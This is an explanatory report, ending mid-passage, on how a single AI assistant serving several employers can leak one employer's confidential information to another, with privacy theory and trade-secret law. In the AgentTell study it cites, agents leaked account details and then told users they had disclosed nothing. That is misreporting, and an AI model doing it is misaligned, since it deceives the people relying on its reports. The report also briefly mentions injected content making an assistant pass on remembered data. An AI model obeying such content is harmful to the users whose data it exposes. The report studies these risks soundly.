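# One AI assistant for a person with several employers: keeping each employer's information separate

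## What happens when one assistant works for a person with several employers?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions using tools such as email, calendars, files and web search. In this report, "assistant" means an agent that acts for one person. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes the typical assistant as working across all of its user's accounts and services, which requires access to the private data in them.

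Many people work for more than one organisation. A freelancer has clients, a company director may sit on several boards, and a doctor may hold posts at two hospitals. Each organisation shares information in confidence, for its own work. If one assistant handles all of this work, it holds every organisation's information and can pass a fact from one to another without being asked. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats such transfers as a threat to contextual integrity, the idea that information should be shared only as the norms of its original setting allow.

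### Mara and her three clients

In this invented example, Mara is a freelance finance adviser with three clients: Alder and Birch, which are rival packaging makers, and Cedar, a hospital. Each client knows that she has others and has a confidentiality agreement with her. She uses one assistant for everything.

In January, Alder emails Mara its plan to cut prices by 10% in March and asks her to check the effect on its margins, which she does with the assistant's help. In February, Birch asks her for a spring sales forecast. A forecast based only on Birch's records is 100,000 units. Including Alder's price cut lowers it to 92,000, because some of Birch's customers will switch to Alder. The lower forecast is better, but only because it uses Alder's confidential plan. Cedar competes with neither company and is not involved, but the same assistant can access its files.

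A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Mara is clearly the assistant's principal, but it is much less clear whether Alder and Birch are also principals while the assistant does work for them, and today's products mostly don't specify this. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and describes assistants that still revolve around one user. The standard chat format has a single "user" role for everything a human types, so anything from Mara's three clients reaches the model under her name.

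### How the assistant comes to hold Alder's plan

The assistant first needs access, and Mara can connect her mailboxes without any special engineering. Until 28 August 2026, a ChatGPT user could connect only one Google account per plugin. Since then, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), users have been able to use several Gmail, Calendar and Contacts accounts in the same conversation. 9to5Mac noted that ChatGPT can pull information from more than one of them when a task requires it. Microsoft explains that a person can also use the Copilot access that comes with one account on documents that belong to another, unless the feature is disabled.

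When Mara types a request, the software around the model gathers her messages, the documents she attaches and whatever the tools return. It puts them in the context window, the text the model can use when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The larger Claude models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), enough for a great many emails. Alder's price plan and Birch's order book can be in the window together, and the model draws on both. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, developers train most models to talk with one user, and not to track who may see what. A model that handles several principals' requests in one window therefore has no reliable record of whose information is whose, and it does worse as the conversation grows.

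Each new conversation starts with a fresh window, but an assistant with persistent memory keeps notes or past conversations and can bring them into later tasks. Claude saves such notes on its own as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The feature is on by default for personal plans and off by default for the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy. ChatGPT uses a background process to create memory from many conversations, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents it as an advantage that users don't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything.

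The memory filters were not designed with Mara's clients in mind. By default, Claude does not store personal matters such as health, religion or politics, but it does store project details and ongoing work, including Alder's price cut.

Ordinary wording can also prompt an assistant to save a note. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave five commercial assistants the life details of made-up users. In some sessions they pasted in text that happened to contain phrases like "remember", as a forwarded email might. Copilot then stored 25% more sensitive details than it did without such phrases, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. An email from Alder that says "please remember that this is not public until March" could have the same effect, even though its author wanted the information kept private. The user might not find the note on the settings page, because the memory that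 users could inspect in the study held on average about 20% less than the assistants had kept.

The last component is the tool call, a structured instruction that the model writes, for instance to search the web for certain words or send a message to an address. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and puts the result back into the context window. Any call to an outside service also sends the call's contents to whoever runs that service.

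### Five routes from Alder to Birch

Alder's plan can reach Birch if the assistant states it directly, uses it without disclosing it, recalls it from memory in a later task, includes it in a search query or tool call sent outside, or refuses a request in a way that hints at it. These routes can combine. For example, recalling a memory only brings the plan back into the context window, and the plan reaches Birch only if the assistant then reveals or uses it in one of the other ways.

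**Direct statement.** The assistant drafts a cover note explaining that the forecast dips because Alder is cutting its prices in March. Mara is in a hurry and sends it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a similar real case from 2025, in which a startup's agent inadvertently disclosed confidential information about a prospective acquisition.

**Use without disclosure.** The note never mentions Alder, but the forecast is 92,000. Birch reduces its production in time and benefits from Alder's secret, even if nobody at Birch wonders where the number came from.

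Birch's sales team might still infer Alder's price cut, though. Suppose the team expected 100,000 units and knows from past years that Birch loses about 0.8% of its volume for every 1% that Alder takes off its prices. From a shortfall of 8%, it could estimate a price cut of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10%. The team would still have to guess that a rival's prices explain the gap, rather than a weak economy, but that is an obvious guess for a packaging maker.

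Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a recipient can work backwards like this in *InferPriv*. They gave models a memory of a user's life, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact such as diabetes, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, flights and meals. A separate model then tried to guess the fact from only the message and the reply. In one example, the reply never mentions diabetes but asks the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

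When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five models tested named the fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But the fact was still among the reader's top three guesses in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, after Huang and colleagues subtracted lucky guesses. They counted a case as a leak if any one of five sampled replies revealed the fact, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The facts were personal secrets, and a price plan might be harder to infer from a forecast, or easier, as the arithmetic above suggests.

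An assistant's wording can also hint at what it is keeping secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models kept a word secret while writing about something else. One report on an unrelated topic included phrases such as "running out of money" and "sufficient capital", which hinted at the secret's theme. A judge asked to pick which of two texts went with a given secret was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Longer, freer writing revealed more than short jokes, which gave away almost nothing. A forecast with three pages of commentary is closer to the longer writing.

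**A later task can recall an earlier memory.** Even if Mara opens a new conversation for Birch and attaches no Alder file, the assistant can still recall a note from January. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT looks for remembered context when that is likely to improve a response. Few things would improve a packaging forecast more than a competitor's price plan. Recall depends on relevance, and the facts most relevant to a rival tend to be highly confidential.

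Mara might keep Alder's work in a separate project, a folder with its own instructions and memory. Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* says that in Claude, chats outside the project can also draw on its memory if the user has memory turned on and has not switched off "Use account memory" for that project. If Mara does Birch's forecast in an ordinary chat, the folder alone does not keep Alder's plan out of that chat. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) describes the same problem of reusing information that was first used legitimately. In its example, a health detail that a user shares with an assistant later influences recommendations in a shopping service.

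**A search query or tool call can disclose an employer's information.** Suppose the assistant needs evidence on how buyers react to price cuts, so it searches the web for packaging makers that lost volume after a rival cut prices by 10% in March. The query includes details of the planned price cut. Memory makes this kind of disclosure easier, since ChatGPT may use remembered details to refine a web search.

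In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix private company documents with web pages, and let an observer see only the web queries. In their worked example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer, Lee's Market, finds the answer in an internal file, and then includes the figure 15% in a web search on a new question. No single query reveals much, but the observer can conclude from all three that the retailer's online traffic grew by 15%. With one small open-weight model, before any privacy training, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Gurung and colleagues call this a stress test because their observer sees every query, while a real one may see only some.

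The observer could be one of Mara's employers. If Mara does Birch's work on a laptop that Birch issued, Birch's IT department may be able to read the queries.

An agent can reveal a fact without typing it. In one scenario in *AgentTell* (2026), an agent opened a help page meant for Premium subscribers, so the site's access log recorded which subscription the user had. The agent then told the user that it had not shared the plan name. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with leaks, the agent's closing message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account details. Mara's assistant would do something similar if it opened a file named "Response to competitor price cuts" in Birch's shared drive a week before anyone at Birch had reason to look at it, and then reported no problems.

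**Refusals can leak secrets.** Suppose the assistant answers Birch's email itself and writes that it can't complete the forecast because it must keep Alder's March price cut confidential. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports a set of 895 adversarial trials in which the protected value was already in the model's context. The final answer leaked the value in 52 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while declining the request. A refusal that doesn't mention the secret may be informative too. If the assistant completes every forecast except the ones that touch a rival's secret, Birch learns something from "I can't help with this one." How much it learns depends on how often the assistant declines for other reasons.

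### Who is in this position

Situations like Mara's are common. Contractors and consultants often have several clients at once, part-time finance chiefs divide their week between companies, and some directors sit on more than one board. Some clinicians work at two hospitals, and some academics advise firms or hold outside posts. In the United States, 9.046 million people, or 5.5% of everyone employed, had more than one job in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by selected demographic and economic characteristics*. About 5.2 million of them combined a full-time main job with a part-time second one, and 375,000 had two full-time jobs.

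Directors' use of AI is the best documented of any group. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports on a survey of 104 directors of US public companies. In the previous six months, 82% had used generative AI for board work, up from 66% in September 2025. Only 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board, and 54% said their company gave directors no guidance. Roughly 30% had used AI to summarise board papers or meeting materials. These often contain privileged and market-sensitive information, according to *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026), a note by the law firm Thompson Coburn.

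In the survey, 49% of the directors had heard of board members using public or consumer AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case in which board materials had gone into a tool outside the approved environment. Perhaps their colleagues use the consumer tools only for background reading, or perhaps nobody asks what they put into them.

Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI tools. In the survey behind Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *Board Practices Quarterly*, most respondents were unsure. Bolton (2026), in *Using AI on board papers*, described directors in Australia who work through board packs with Claude and Copilot, often before their company has a policy. The telecoms company Telstra instead built its own AI agent for its board. That gives Telstra control over its own papers, but a director who sits on three boards may still want one assistant for all of them.

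Nobody appears to have counted how many people use one assistant for several organisations, and none of these figures measures it. The jobs figure includes many people whose second job involves no secrets and no AI, and it may leave out freelancers like Mara, whose three clients can count as one self-employed job. The directors' survey covered AI use, but not how many boards each director serves on or whether they use the same account for all of them.

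### Two similar problems with different causes

A company that buys a cloud service normally gets a tenant, a separate area within the shared system. If the separation fails and Birch's staff can open Alder's files, the provider has mixed up its customers' data and has to fix it. A provider can also expose one customer's data to another by training a model on it. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, Amazon warned its employees in 2023 against sharing confidential information with ChatGPT, after finding outputs that closely resembled Amazon's own data. OpenAI now excludes business workspaces from training by default, but users of personal accounts have to check a setting.

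Mara's case involves no failure of this kind. Alder sent her the plan, she gave the assistant access to her mailbox, and every permission check passes. Perfect separation between tenants would not have helped, because Mara is a legitimate user of both.

Accidental disclosure also differs from theft and from attacks by outsiders. Mara could copy Alder's plan and sell it to Birch, with or without an assistant, but she would know what she was doing. An outsider could also plant text that tricks the assistant into disclosing information. Jarin and colleagues showed that this is feasible. In a test with content crafted for the purpose, Gemini passed on remembered personal details to an email recipient at a rate of 31.9%, but that rate doesn't measure how often an assistant leaks by accident. When Mara sends Birch the 92,000 forecast, nobody has attacked her, she doesn't want to betray Alder, and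 she may not even know that the number draws on Alder's plan.

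## When is it wrong for information to move from one job to another?

Mara's clients hire her partly for what she has learned elsewhere, so she would be of little use to them if no information could move between her jobs. The difficulty is telling harmless transfers from wrong ones. The best-known account of the difference is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech.

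### Five parameters

Nissenbaum (2004) set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which is about surveillance in public, such as street cameras and shopper cards. Existing theories handled these cases badly because they covered only government intrusion, sensitive facts and private spaces, and a shop that records its customers' purchases involves none of these. Nissenbaum proposed that each social setting has norms about which information is appropriate there and how people may pass it on, and that breaking those norms violates privacy.

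In her later paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes each flow of information with five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). When Alder emails Mara its price plan, Alder is both subject and sender, Mara, as its finance adviser, is the recipient, the information type is unannounced prices, and the transmission principle is "in confidence". Other transmission principles include consent, sale and legal obligation.

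The parameters describe people by role, so Mara is an appropriate recipient of the plan as Alder's adviser but not as Birch's. An assistant that stores everything under a single "user" loses that distinction.

All five parameters matter because people fill in a missing one for themselves. Two large surveys that Nissenbaum cites found that people read an incomplete description differently. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* give the survey template, which for Mara becomes "Is it acceptable for Mara to share Alder's price plan with Birch without Alder's consent?" If the question left out "without Alder's consent", the answer could be yes.

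Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whether it is appropriate, and she has no presumption against sharing. Asking only whether a fact is secret or public gives bad answers. If secrets can never be shared, Alder can't send the plan to Mara and she can't check the margins. If sharing a fact with an outsider makes it public, the plan lost its protection when Alder sent it. US law long took roughly this second view of personal data, according to Mihailis Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article that is otherwise hostile to Nissenbaum's theory.

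A flow of information that breaks a norm is presumed wrong, but the presumption can be overturned. To decide, Nissenbaum would weigh the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Leaks can defeat those purposes. She gives the example of medicine, where patients who expect leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, endangering their own health and other people's. Similarly, if clients expected Mara's assistant to leak, they would give her vaguer numbers and get worse advice.

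### A norm written in logic

A computer can check a norm only if someone writes it precisely. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), including Nissenbaum, did this in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* using temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about the order of events. They needed it because many privacy rules depend on order. For example, Nissenbaum cites a US health rule under which a hospital may show patients their psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has already approved it.

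Alder's agreement with Mara has the same shape. In notation like that of Barth and colleagues, it becomes:

□ ∀p ∀m ( send(Mara, p, m) ∧ contains(m, Alder, price-plan) ∧ ¬inrole(p, Alder-staff) → ◆ consent(Alder, p) )

- □ means "at every moment", so the norm never lapses.
- ∀p ∀m means "for every recipient p and every message m".
- send(Mara, p, m) means that Mara, or her assistant on her behalf, sends m to p.
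- contains(m, Alder, price-plan) means that m carries information about Alder of the type "price plan".
- ¬ means "not", so ¬inrole(p, Alder-staff) is true of anyone who does not work for Alder.
- ∧ means "and", and the arrow → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".
- ◆ means "at some earlier moment", and consent(Alder, p) means that Alder agrees to p having the plan.

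Under this norm, Mara may not send Alder's price plan to anyone outside Alder unless Alder has already agreed. If she emails it to Birch on 12 February, consent given on 10 February satisfies the norm, but consent given on 14 February does not, because ◆ covers only the past. A realistic version would add an exception for prices that Alder has already announced.

This is a negative norm, which forbids a flow unless some condition is met. A positive norm permits a flow, for example "Mara may send Birch the forecasts that Birch asks for". *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, combines the two kinds by accepting a flow if at least one positive norm allows it and it satisfies every negative norm that applies. The positive norm allows the cover note that tells Birch about Alder's price cut, since the note comes with a forecast that Birch requested, but the note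 violates the negative norm, so the flow is unacceptable.

The approach works on real laws. Datta and colleagues wrote out the whole US health privacy rule in a later version of the logic, which replaces symbols like ◆ with explicit times, and checked simulated records against it. Their program can determine who sent what to whom and when, but not why. A human has to decide whether a hospital disclosed a record "for treatment", and the program marks the answer as unknown until someone supplies it.

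### Four flows in Mara's work

The sender in each of these is Mara's assistant, acting for her.

| What moves | Subject | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's price plan | Alder | Birch | Unannounced prices | In confidence | Wrong |
| A spreadsheet method learned at Alder | Alder, or nobody | Birch | General skill, or Alder's own model | Unclear | Disputed |
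| Mara's busy hours | Mara | All three clients | Availability | Mara's choice | Acceptable |
| A Cedar patient's name in an email to Alder | The patient | Alder | Being a hospital patient | Medical confidentiality | Wrong |

The price plan is the easiest case to judge. The recipient is a direct rival, Alder hasn't consented, and both the norm and the purpose of the setting weigh against sharing it.

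It is nearly as clear that the patient's name shouldn't move to Alder, even though Alder and Cedar don't compete and Alder has no use for it. If the assistant tells Alder that the margins will be a day late because Mara is still correcting a named patient's bill, Alder learns that this person has been in hospital. If the patient also worked in Alder's warehouse, the same name would be harmless in an email about the warehouse rota, because the information type would be "employee". Consent also works differently here. Alder can release its own price plan, but Cedar has no right to release the patient's name just because it gave the name to Mara.

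The assistant can share Mara's busy hours with her clients as long as the calendar shows only "busy". Each client knows that she has others and needs to know when she is free. Sharing the titles of her appointments as well would be wrong, because Birch would see "Alder: March price cut" in its view of her calendar.

People could reasonably disagree about the spreadsheet. Suppose that while working for Alder, Mara worked out a neat way to split costs into fixed and variable ones and see how the margin responds to price. If any competent adviser could have built it, it is part of her skill, like the skills from earlier clients that Alder benefited from. If Alder paid her to develop it and regards it as an advantage over Birch, Alder has a case for keeping it to itself. The five parameters help identify this as a disagreement about the information type, but they don't settle it.

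An assistant makes the spreadsheet case harder. On her own, Mara would remember the method and rebuild the spreadsheet at Birch with Birch's numbers. An assistant may copy the file, with Alder's cost per tonne of cardboard still in a hidden column. Even someone who thinks the method may be reused at Birch should object to copying the file.

### An employer's secret is not personal information

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of *personal* information, but Alder is not a person. The norm that protects its plan is also unusual because it comes from a contract between two parties rather than a custom shared by a whole society.

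Much of the theory still applies. Norms in Nissenbaum's sense can be explicit or implicit and can come from many sources, and "in confidence" is one of her examples of a transmission principle. Nissenbaum (2007) gave the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of these norms, and lawyers owe confidentiality to companies as well as to people. She and several computer scientists have also applied the theory to detecting data leaks, in a paper listed in Tschantz and Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019).

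The justification carries over less well because some of the reasons for protecting personal information, such as autonomy and freedom from embarrassment, don't apply to a packaging maker. The remaining reasons are Alder's commercial interests and the need for clients to be frank with their advisers. These are good reasons to keep a price plan from a rival, but they are weaker if the secret is that a coating on Alder's food cartons is toxic. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, and the case for telling a regulator about the cartons is at least as strong.

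A contract also deserves less deference than the norms Nissenbaum usually discusses. She gives settled norms the benefit of the doubt because she takes them to reflect a balance among many people's interests, though she concedes that critics may find this naive, since powerful people also settle norms. A confidentiality agreement drafted by Alder's lawyer doesn't reflect that kind of balance. It might cover everything Mara learns at Alder, including the spreadsheet method. So the contract is strong evidence of what Alder expects, but an overbroad clause doesn't make a flow of information wrong in Nissenbaum's sense, even if it is legally enforceable.

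### Using a secret without passing it on

The theory has more trouble with the forecast of 92,000 units. Its five parameters describe a transfer from a sender to a recipient, but Alder's plan was never transferred. In the formula above, contains(m, Alder, price-plan) is false for a message that contains only Birch's forecast, so the left side of the arrow is false and the message satisfies the norm.

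One reply is to treat the forecast as an indirect transfer of the rival's plan. The formal model of Barth and colleagues can accommodate this, because it includes pairs of attributes for computing one from another, as Radics (2009) summarises it in *Privacy in Context*. If a pair linked "forecast shortfall" to "rival's price cut", the forecast could count as containing the plan. But somebody has to think of the pair first, and one could work out a great many things from a forecast.

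Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that an inferred fact needs its own assessment, and that how someone derived it doesn't determine who may have it. She describes a "data food chain" in which people derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones, as the retailer Target did when it worked out from shopping records which customers were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they hold the purchase records legitimately, they may also hold whatever they infer from them. Nissenbaum rejects this assumption, along with the reverse one a critic could make, that the strict norms for information about pregnancy apply to every purchase of vitamins.

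For Mara, this means the 92,000 forecast should be judged by its effects, not by whether it is for Birch and about Birch or whether Alder's plan went into it. Birch could infer the price cut from the forecast and respond in time, so giving Birch the forecast is wrong for about the same reasons as the cover note.

But suppose Alder had planned a cut of only 1%. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, the forecast would fall to 99,200, a drop Birch's team would take for ordinary error. Nobody at Birch could infer anything from it, but Birch would still be using Alder's secret to plan its production. Judged only by what Birch learns, almost nothing is wrong here. The objection has to be that Alder gave Mara the plan for one purpose and she may not use it for another.

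Anupam Datta, one of Nissenbaum's co-authors, has urged her to add "use" as a sixth parameter for such cases, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". Her reason is company takeovers. If one firm may not send its customer data to another, it seems odd that the second can get the data by buying the first. Mara's assistant is in a similar position because it already holds both clients' information and doesn't need to send anything across. Datta and colleagues built use and purpose into their logic, but their program can't check purpose by itself.

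Adding use as a sixth parameter seems right for this subject, but use has to be defined narrowly. Mara can't forget Alder's plan, so if every influence on her judgement counted as use, she could never advise two rivals. Yet Alder and Birch both accepted that she has other clients. A workable norm would forbid her to put Alder's plan into Birch's forecast but allow her to rely on the instincts she has picked up over the years. The norm can be stricter for an AI assistant, because software can produce the forecast from Birch's records alone.

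### Assistants have few settled norms

The theory compares a flow of information with the norms of its setting, but assistants are so new that few norms cover them yet. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider distinguish a breach, where a flow departs from a norm, from a lacuna, where no norm covers the flow. Both lead to the same fuller evaluation.

An obvious way to fill a gap is by analogy, but the analogies for assistants conflict. Whether Mara has sent Alder's plan to anyone by pasting it into her assistant depends on which analogy we use. If the assistant is like a notebook, she hasn't. If it is like a secretary who works only for her, she has sent the plan to someone who shares her duty of confidence, and most clients would accept that. If it is like an outside contractor, Alder would expect her to ask first.

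Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, considers this kind of ambiguity a basic flaw. He predicts that if neutral judges applied contextual integrity to disputes between individuals and companies that collect data, the companies would win over time. Supporters of the theory compare Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' history confidential. Google would instead compare its users to customers. Diamantis adds that even if the library comparison held, Google could demand a driving licence before each search, because libraries require proof of identity before they issue a card. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), who support the theory, admit part of the problem and report that "more work is needed" on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

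Nissenbaum answers that the analogy is optional. One can describe a new flow with the five parameters and evaluate it directly by interests, values and purposes. This works reasonably well for the assistant's memory, whether or not the assistant resembles a notebook. Keeping Alder's plan for Alder's next task helps Alder and Mara and hurts nobody, while recalling it for Birch's forecast harms Alder and makes clients less frank.

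Diamantis objects to this step too. The values include freedom, wealth, efficiency, security and democracy, and because the theory doesn't rank them, a judge could defend almost any result by choosing which to stress. He is right about hard cases such as the spreadsheet dispute, where efficiency favours Birch, the reward for investment favours Alder, and the theory gives no way to choose between them. The price plan is an easier case because most of the considerations support the same result.

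One could also ask people what they expect. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed translating users' privacy expectations into rules in Datalog, a logic programming language, so that software could check information flows against them. A survey of advisers and their clients might provide the expectations needed to write such rules for assistants.

Expectations can shift, however, and Diamantis thinks companies can shift them on purpose. If a firm loosens its practices slowly, each step looks normal by the time anyone challenges it. He adds that courts' mistakes would accumulate in companies' favor, because a company can slightly alter a practice that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, while people get used to a practice that a judge wrongly permits, and it becomes the norm for judging the next one. Default-on memory could start such a shift for assistants. If clients come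 to assume that an adviser's assistant remembers everything, pooled memory will conform to the norm.

This worry applies more to Cedar's patients than to Alder. Diamantis has in mind individual consumers against large companies. Alder is a company with a lawyer and a signed agreement, whose terms stay just as strict when habits change. Cedar's patients are more like his consumers, because they have no contract with Mara and will probably never learn that her assistant has their names.

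Diamantis suggests three repairs: give priority to one party's view of the context, rank the values, and ban some practices outright. He doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, but he offers no rival theory and concedes that every available alternative may be worse. That doubt hardly matters to someone configuring an assistant, and the first and third repairs are easy to adopt. The assistant can let Alder decide by default what is confidential about Alder, and it can have a flat rule against taking unannounced prices to a competitor.

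### Harmless pieces can add up to a secret

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging each flow separately, as this section has done so far, misses harms that arise only from a sequence of flows. It calls a privacy harm "compositional" when every step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened if any step were missing, and the whole chain takes information out of its original setting, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person.

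In the paper's main example, a cancer survivor lives in a country where the law lets survivors keep an old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about fearing a relapse, and the chatbot saves this in its memory. Later, the chatbot helps the survivor fill in an insurance questionnaire. Its draft doesn't mention cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The legal protection has failed, even though the chatbot company finds its memory store secure and the insurer finds its software accurate.

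KC and colleagues acknowledge two objections to their claim that every step is lawful. Reusing the health notes for insurance might already breach the European rule that limits the use of data to its original purpose, and the insurer might break the survivors' law if that law covers indirect hints. They reply that nobody would notice either breach by reviewing one step alone. The reply is persuasive for the example, but they make a legal argument and give no evidence of how often such chains occur.

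Something similar could happen to Mara even if nobody used Alder's plan. Birch can see from her calendar that she is busy for all of the last week of February, and from her automatic reply that she is with a client in Leeds, where Alder has its head office. A trade newsletter reports that Alder has delayed its spring price list. Birch's sales director combines these facts and guesses that Alder is about to change its prices.

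Alder has lost its secret, partly through Mara, but she didn't pass on anything that Alder gave her in confidence. Birch broke no promise, and companies routinely draw conclusions about their rivals from small pieces of information like these. It is therefore doubtful that KC and colleagues' third condition is met, and their definition, which they wrote for harm to individuals, doesn't clearly settle whether anyone did something wrong.

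Nissenbaum retells an older puzzle of this kind, by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest lets slip at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest then mentions that they were the first person to confess to him. The priest named nobody, but he was the one who knew what his remark could reveal and should have been more careful. Mara's assistant is in the same position because it can see the calendar, the automatic reply and the price plan. It could in principle notice that the calendar and the automatic reply point to the price plan.

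If it acted on that, it would be using Alder's secret to decide what to tell Birch. A calendar that suddenly goes blank in the last week of February is itself a clue. Nissenbaum's discussion of inferred data offers a better option, which is to restrict the information that goes into an inference, as one might restrict the ingredients of a bomb. The US government proposed registering buyers of larger amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser after bombers had used it, although it is harmless on most farms. Mara could have her assistant offer every client a few free slots instead of her busy hours, and leave her location out of every automatic reply. If she did this all year for all three clients, Birch could learn nothing from it about Alder's plans for March.

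## What does the law let a person, and their assistant, carry between employers?

Contextual integrity doesn't clearly settle whether Mara may reuse her spreadsheet method at Birch, but a court would have to decide if Alder sued her over it. Judges start by distinguishing a worker's general skill, which the worker can take anywhere, from an employer's confidential information, which they must still protect after the job ends.

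### General skill and trade secrets

In Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis explain that US workers may use their general knowledge and skills in a new job, even if they gained them in an old one. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), employers likewise cannot rely on trade secret protection to stop people from using skills and experience they gained honestly in their ordinary work.

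In a California case, the lock maker Schlage tried to stop its former vice-president of sales, Douglas Whyte, from working for its rival Kwikset. Whyte argued that Schlage's cost and pricing information was only a general way of doing business. Fybel (2002) explained for the court of appeal in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* that a company's own costs, margins and prices can be trade secrets, but pricing formulas commonly used across an industry are not.

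On that approach, Mara can probably split any client's costs into fixed and variable, but she can't take the hidden column that lists Alder's cost per tonne of cardboard. Alder might still claim a method that it paid her to invent, but it would have to describe the method precisely enough to separate it from what competent advisers already know. The court found Schlage's category "information about Schlage's new products" too broad to meet that test.

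The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which govinfo's *Title 18* reproduces. Under the Act, almost any kind of business information can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. To win a case, the owner must also prove that the defendant misappropriated the secret and that this caused or threatened damage.

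Alder's price plan should qualify as a trade secret. Alder has a confidentiality agreement with Mara, and Birch could use the plan to match or undercut the new prices. The court in Schlage's case treated pricing data as valuable because a competitor could use it this way. The protection lasts only until Alder announces the prices.

Misappropriation includes using a secret as well as disclosing it, so the 92,000 forecast is easier to analyze under the law than under Nissenbaum's theory. Knowledge is harder to establish. Mara is liable for a use only if she knew, or had reason to know, that she had received the information under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. She knows that about the plan, but she may not know that the assistant used it in the forecast. Alder would reply that Mara gave one assistant both clients' files and had every reason to expect this.

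Birch is in a better position. If it doesn't suspect where the forecast came from, it hasn't misappropriated anything, though any use after a letter from Alder could be misappropriation. The Birch sales director who guessed Alder's plans from a calendar and a trade newsletter probably did nothing unlawful, because the Act permits independent derivation.

British law is similar. The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 use the European definition, and Sprintlaw's *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018* summarises the test as whether information is secret, valuable and protected by reasonable steps. According to Rollits' *New Statutory law to Protect Trade Secrets*, the older claim for breach of confidence continues alongside the Regulations, so Alder could bring both claims.

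### Contracts, directorships and inside information

A confidentiality agreement can protect information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret, and it can forbid using the information as well as disclosing it. Employees owe their employer an implied duty of secrecy even without such an agreement. A freelancer's duties depend more on what she signed, so Mara should check whether each agreement covers use.

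The US Act also limits what an agreement can do. People who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer have immunity under trade secret law, which would matter if Mara learned that the coating on Alder's food cartons was toxic. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* points out that this part of the Act covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. If Alder leaves the required notice of the immunity out of Mara's agreement, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the Act.

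Directors also have a duty under section 175 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 to avoid conflicts of interest, including those that come from exploiting the company's information, even if the company couldn't have used it. The duty not to exploit that information continues after the director leaves. A board can often authorise a director to hold a second post, but that doesn't automatically permit the director to use the board's papers there.

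If Alder's shares trade publicly, its planned price cut may also be inside information, meaning precise, unpublished information that would probably move the share price significantly. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and its British version forbid people to trade on such information, recommend trades based on it, or disclose it outside the normal course of their work. US law also prohibits trading on information in breach of a duty to its source. Suppose Mara's assistant also helps with her savings and suggests in February that she sell her Alder shares. If she sells, she will have trouble convincing a regulator that the planned price cut didn't influence her, because she knew about it herself.

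### Inevitable disclosure

An employer sometimes goes to court before anyone has leaked anything, arguing that a former employee can't do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. This argument is called the inevitable disclosure doctrine. FisherBroyles (2026) traces it to cases such as B. F. Goodrich's suit against Wohlgemuth, an employee who left for a competitor. An Ohio court granted an injunction in that case with no evidence that he had disclosed any secrets.

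The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the full judgment. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's Californian business, and in November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, which made the sports drink Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's prices, its three-year strategy and its "attack plans" for particular markets in 1995. PepsiCo argued that he couldn't help relying on its plans when he made decisions for Quaker. It didn't allege that he had taken its formulas or customer lists.

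The federal appeals court agreed, in these steps:

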